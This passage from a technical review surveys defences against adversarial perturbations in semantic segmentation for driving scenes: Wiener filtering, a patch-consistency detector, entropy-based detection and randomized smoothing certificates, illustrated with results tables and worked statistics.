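G is 0.9 where the image is nine times as strong as the perturbation, so the filter changes little there, and 0.2 where the perturbation is four times as strong as the image, so the filter removes most of the signal. The perturbation in a new image is unknown, so Kapoor and colleagues averaged G over attacked Cityscapes training images. This works only because the pattern varies so little between images.

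Averaged over the attacks, the filter raised mIoU by about 6 points for ICNet and 3 for FCN, and lowered it by about half a point on clean images. A filter built from one attack generalised to the others and did slightly better than one built from all of them, with gains of 8 points for ICNet and 3.4 for FCN. JPEG compression, median blurring and coarser colours helped only marginally.

Six points is a modest gain. The scrambling attack by Bär and colleagues left ICNet with 4.6% mIoU, and six more points would not make such a network usable. Some of the attacks in the average targeted cars or pedestrians, but a single class has little weight in mIoU, so we can't tell from the average whether pedestrians reappeared in the segmentation.

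Kapoor and colleagues tested an attacker who knew of the filter. They used BPDA, a technique for defences that are hard to differentiate, which runs the real filter forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. The Wiener filter beat every other single cleaning method in this test. But a Wiener filter is easy to differentiate because, apart from rounding, it multiplies each frequency by a fixed number. An attacker can therefore get the exact gradient by applying the same filter to the gradient at its output. An iterative attack with that gradient would be a harder test, and it could shift the perturbation into frequencies that the filter leaves almost unchanged.

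### Comparing labels in overlapping patches

A detector doesn't have to restore the correct labels. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, built one on the observation that a perturbation computed for a whole image loses much of its effect when the network receives only part of it. Their test works as follows:

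1. Cut out a random patch of 512 × 512 pixels, and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
2. Segment the two patches separately.
3. Compare the two label maps where the patches overlap, using mIoU as the measure of agreement.
4. Repeat for K pairs and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold set on clean images.

The overlap covers roughly 77% to 88% of each patch, so most pixels keep most of their surroundings, and a clean image gets nearly the same labels both times.

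Xiao and colleagues attacked two networks with DAG and with Houdini, an attack whose loss includes the task's own error measure. The target label maps either formed the shape of a cartoon cat or contained a single class. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. They compared their detector with a simpler one that blurs the image and checks whether the labels change. The table shows AUC on Cityscapes for a dilated residual network.

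| Detector | Attacker unaware of the test | Aware, DAG, plain | Aware, DAG, cat | Aware, Houdini, plain | Aware, Houdini, cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, strength 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Patches, K = 1 | 91–94% | 98% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Patches, K = 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patches, K = 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The blur detector made no errors until an attacker who knew about it added the blur to the network as an extra layer. The attacked cat images then looked more consistent than every clean image. Cleaning methods tested only against attackers who did not know about them may fail in the same way.

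The patch test is harder to evade because the attacker can't predict which patches the defender will draw. The adaptive attack therefore drew K random patches at every step and pushed both the whole image and the patches towards the target. Xiao and colleagues gave it 300 steps, about three times as many as the ordinary attack needed on average. With 50 pairs, the lowest AUC on BDD, a second driving dataset, was 93%, when the attacker also used 50 patches.

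These are strong results, but the adaptive attacks could be improved. The published DAG version stops optimising a pixel in the patches once that pixel has the target label in the whole image, even if its label in a patch is still correct. The Houdini version has no such restriction and was also detected almost every time, so the restriction can't fully explain the results. Optimising over many random crops for thousands of steps might produce perturbations that survive cropping. A similar change helped transfer attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that perturbations barely transferred between segmentation networks, but Gu and colleagues later made them transfer well with dynamic scaling, which resizes the image at random during the attack. Published attempts by other researchers to defeat the patch test are hard to find, so the evidence for it comes mainly from attacks its inventors built.

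The targets also made detection easier, because they replaced the labels of an entire street. An attack that erases one pedestrian leaves the rest of the scene consistent. Suppose two patches overlap in 100 pixels, and four of these are labelled pedestrian in one patch but road in the other, while the rest are road in both. The IoU for road is 96%. Xiao and colleagues' score averages only over classes that appear in both label maps, so it is also 96%. If it counted the missing pedestrian as zero, it would be 48%. If the attack erases the pedestrian in both patches, comparing them cannot reveal the attack.

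False alarms also matter. For BDD, the researchers set the threshold so that at least 95% of clean images passed. A network that processes 20 images a second could then raise a false alarm as often as once a second on average.

### Detecting uncertainty and mismatched edges

The patch test with K = 50 needs 100 extra segmentations, which cover as many pixels as 12.5 full-size images. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) uses only the output of a single run. It measures each pixel's entropy, which tends to be higher in attacked regions. Entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one class and, after scaling, 1 if all classes are equally likely. The earlier road pixel, with probabilities of 0.703, 0.192 and 0.105, has an entropy of 0.73. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be 0.10.

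One version of the detector averages entropy and two related measures over the image, then feeds these averages and the mean probability of each class to a small classifier. It can train on clean images alone or on examples from one attack that does not appear in the test. Across several attacks and five networks on Cityscapes, including two transformers, the method reached an average optimal detection accuracy of 89.36%.

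Maag and colleagues assume that the detector stays private even when the attacker has full access to the segmentation network. An attacker who knew the detector could add a term to the loss that keeps the entropy at its usual level. Their result is therefore not directly comparable with the patch test's results against adaptive attacks.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) uses a network that predicts both labels and depth. The outline of a car should appear in the same place in the image, the label map and the depth map, so the detector measures how well the edges agree between each pair of these. The network is also trained to make them agree. The paper reports that the detector works against Orthogonal-PGD, an adaptive attack designed to fool a network and its detector together, which had defeated most detectors for classifiers. An attacker has to produce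 false labels and false depth with matching edges, which is harder than changing the labels alone but still possible.

### A vote over noisy copies

A proof of robustness covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing gets such a proof by adding random noise to many copies of an image and combining the network's predictions for them. For classifiers, the result is the class predicted most often. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) extended the method to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*.

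Treating a whole label map as one class would not work, because almost every noisy copy produces a slightly different map and none wins a majority. Certifying every pixel and requiring all of them to pass fails too, since a single unstable pixel at the edge of an object would spoil the result for the image. Fischer and colleagues therefore let pixels abstain:

1. Segment ten noisy copies and note the most frequent class at each pixel.
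2. Segment at least 100 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Reusing the first ten would bias the count.
3. Test for each pixel whether the class would win more than a share τ of the vote over all possible noise.
4. Correct for the number of tests. Pixels that pass keep their class, and all others abstain.

If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

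where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A perturbation with a Euclidean (L2) length of ‖δ‖ moves the centre of the noise by that distance. It can reduce a class's share of the vote from p to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.6745 and the radius is 0.1686 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 can lower a 75% share to 61% at worst. A perturbation of length 0.1686 can lower it to 50%, where the class may lose its majority.

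### Certifying one road pixel

Suppose the network labels a pixel as road in 98 of 100 noisy copies. If road's true share were only 75%, the probability of 98 or more votes for road would be about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a single pixel, 89 votes would be enough to keep the risk of a false certificate below 0.1%.

But a full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so a 0.1% risk at each could result in up to about 2,100 false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of pixels, which lowers the limit for each pixel to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The pixel with 98 votes still passes, but one with 97 votes fails because its p-value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

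Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which can certify more pixels at the same total risk. It ranks the pixels from strongest to weakest evidence and divides the permitted risk only by the number of pixels left. If 90% of the pixels have at least 98 votes, the limit for the next one is 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, so 97 votes are enough. With either correction, the chance that the image contains even one false certificate stays below 0.1%.

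The pixel's radius is 0.1686 whether it gets 98 votes or 100, because the radius depends on τ, not the vote count. A larger τ gives a larger radius but requires more copies. With τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote of 100 would not be enough to certify the pixel, because a pixel with a true share of 95% would produce such a vote 0.6% of the time. Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies for that setting.

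According to their theorem, the output at a certified pixel stays the same under attack, even if that output is an abstention. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the leading class stays the same. That class's share can fall from above 75% to just above 50%, and a new test on the attacked image might then abstain. An attacker may therefore be able to turn a label into an abstention, but not into a different label. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the original label was correct.

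### Results on Cityscapes

Fischer and colleagues tested HRNet, a convolutional network, on 100 images. In the certified rows, accuracy counts only pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified. Their IoU is averaged over images as well as classes, so it is not directly comparable with pooled mIoU.

| Network and image size | σ | τ | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
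|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full size | – | – | – | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Trained with noise, full size | – | – | – | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.52 |
| Certified, full size | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| Certified, full size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| Certified, half size | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| Certified, half size | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 49% | 16% | 229 |

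Most of the loss in mIoU comes from the network that does the voting, which has to train on noisy images. The vote itself reduces accuracy only slightly, because the network abstains mostly where it would have been wrong or where the benchmark ignores the label. Halving the image size helps with strong noise because it averages some of the noise away.

Running time is the obvious obstacle. The method takes 93 seconds to process one image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.3 kilometres in that time. Fischer and colleagues had not optimised their code, and the statistical tests took about 30 of those seconds, but the method still has to run the network more than a hundred times per image.

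Later work addresses different weaknesses. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before segmenting it. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by falling back on broader classes, so a pixel whose votes split between car and truck may still be certified as "vehicle".

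*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses Lipschitz networks, which can certify a pixel's label in a single run, without a vote. For example, if the gap between a pixel's two highest logits is 1.3 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of perturbation length, no perturbation shorter than 0.65 can change the label.

### Why an L2 radius does not cover 8/255

All of these certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, whereas most attacks limit each colour value separately. The length is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it grows with the number of values that change. If an attack moves all 6,291,456 values of a Cityscapes image by 8/255, the length is

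(8/255) · √6,291,456 = 78.7,

or about 470 times the radius of 0.1686. Even a change of only 0.25/255 at every value has a length of 2.5.

Within a radius of 0.1686, an attacker can change 1,848 values by one colour level, or 28 values by eight levels, which is about nine pixels in an image of two million. The guarantee is still useful, because well-chosen perturbations this small can do damage. In one example, Fischer and colleagues corrupted the label map of an undefended HRNet with a perturbation no longer than 0.16. But 88% certified accuracy at this radius cannot be compared with a network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

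Stronger noise would not close the gap. The radius would have to be 9.8 to cover a change of one level at every value. With τ = 0.75, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 14.6, on a scale where the whole range from black to white is 1, and no street would be recognisable under that much noise. Fischer and colleagues point out that their voting scheme also works with other kinds of noise and other measures of size, but their Cityscapes results are all for Euclidean length.

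A printed patch also lies outside these radii because it changes thousands of neighbouring pixels by large amounts, so defences against patches work differently. Demasked smoothing, which Maag and colleagues describe, masks parts of the image and fills them in from their surroundings before the network segments the result.
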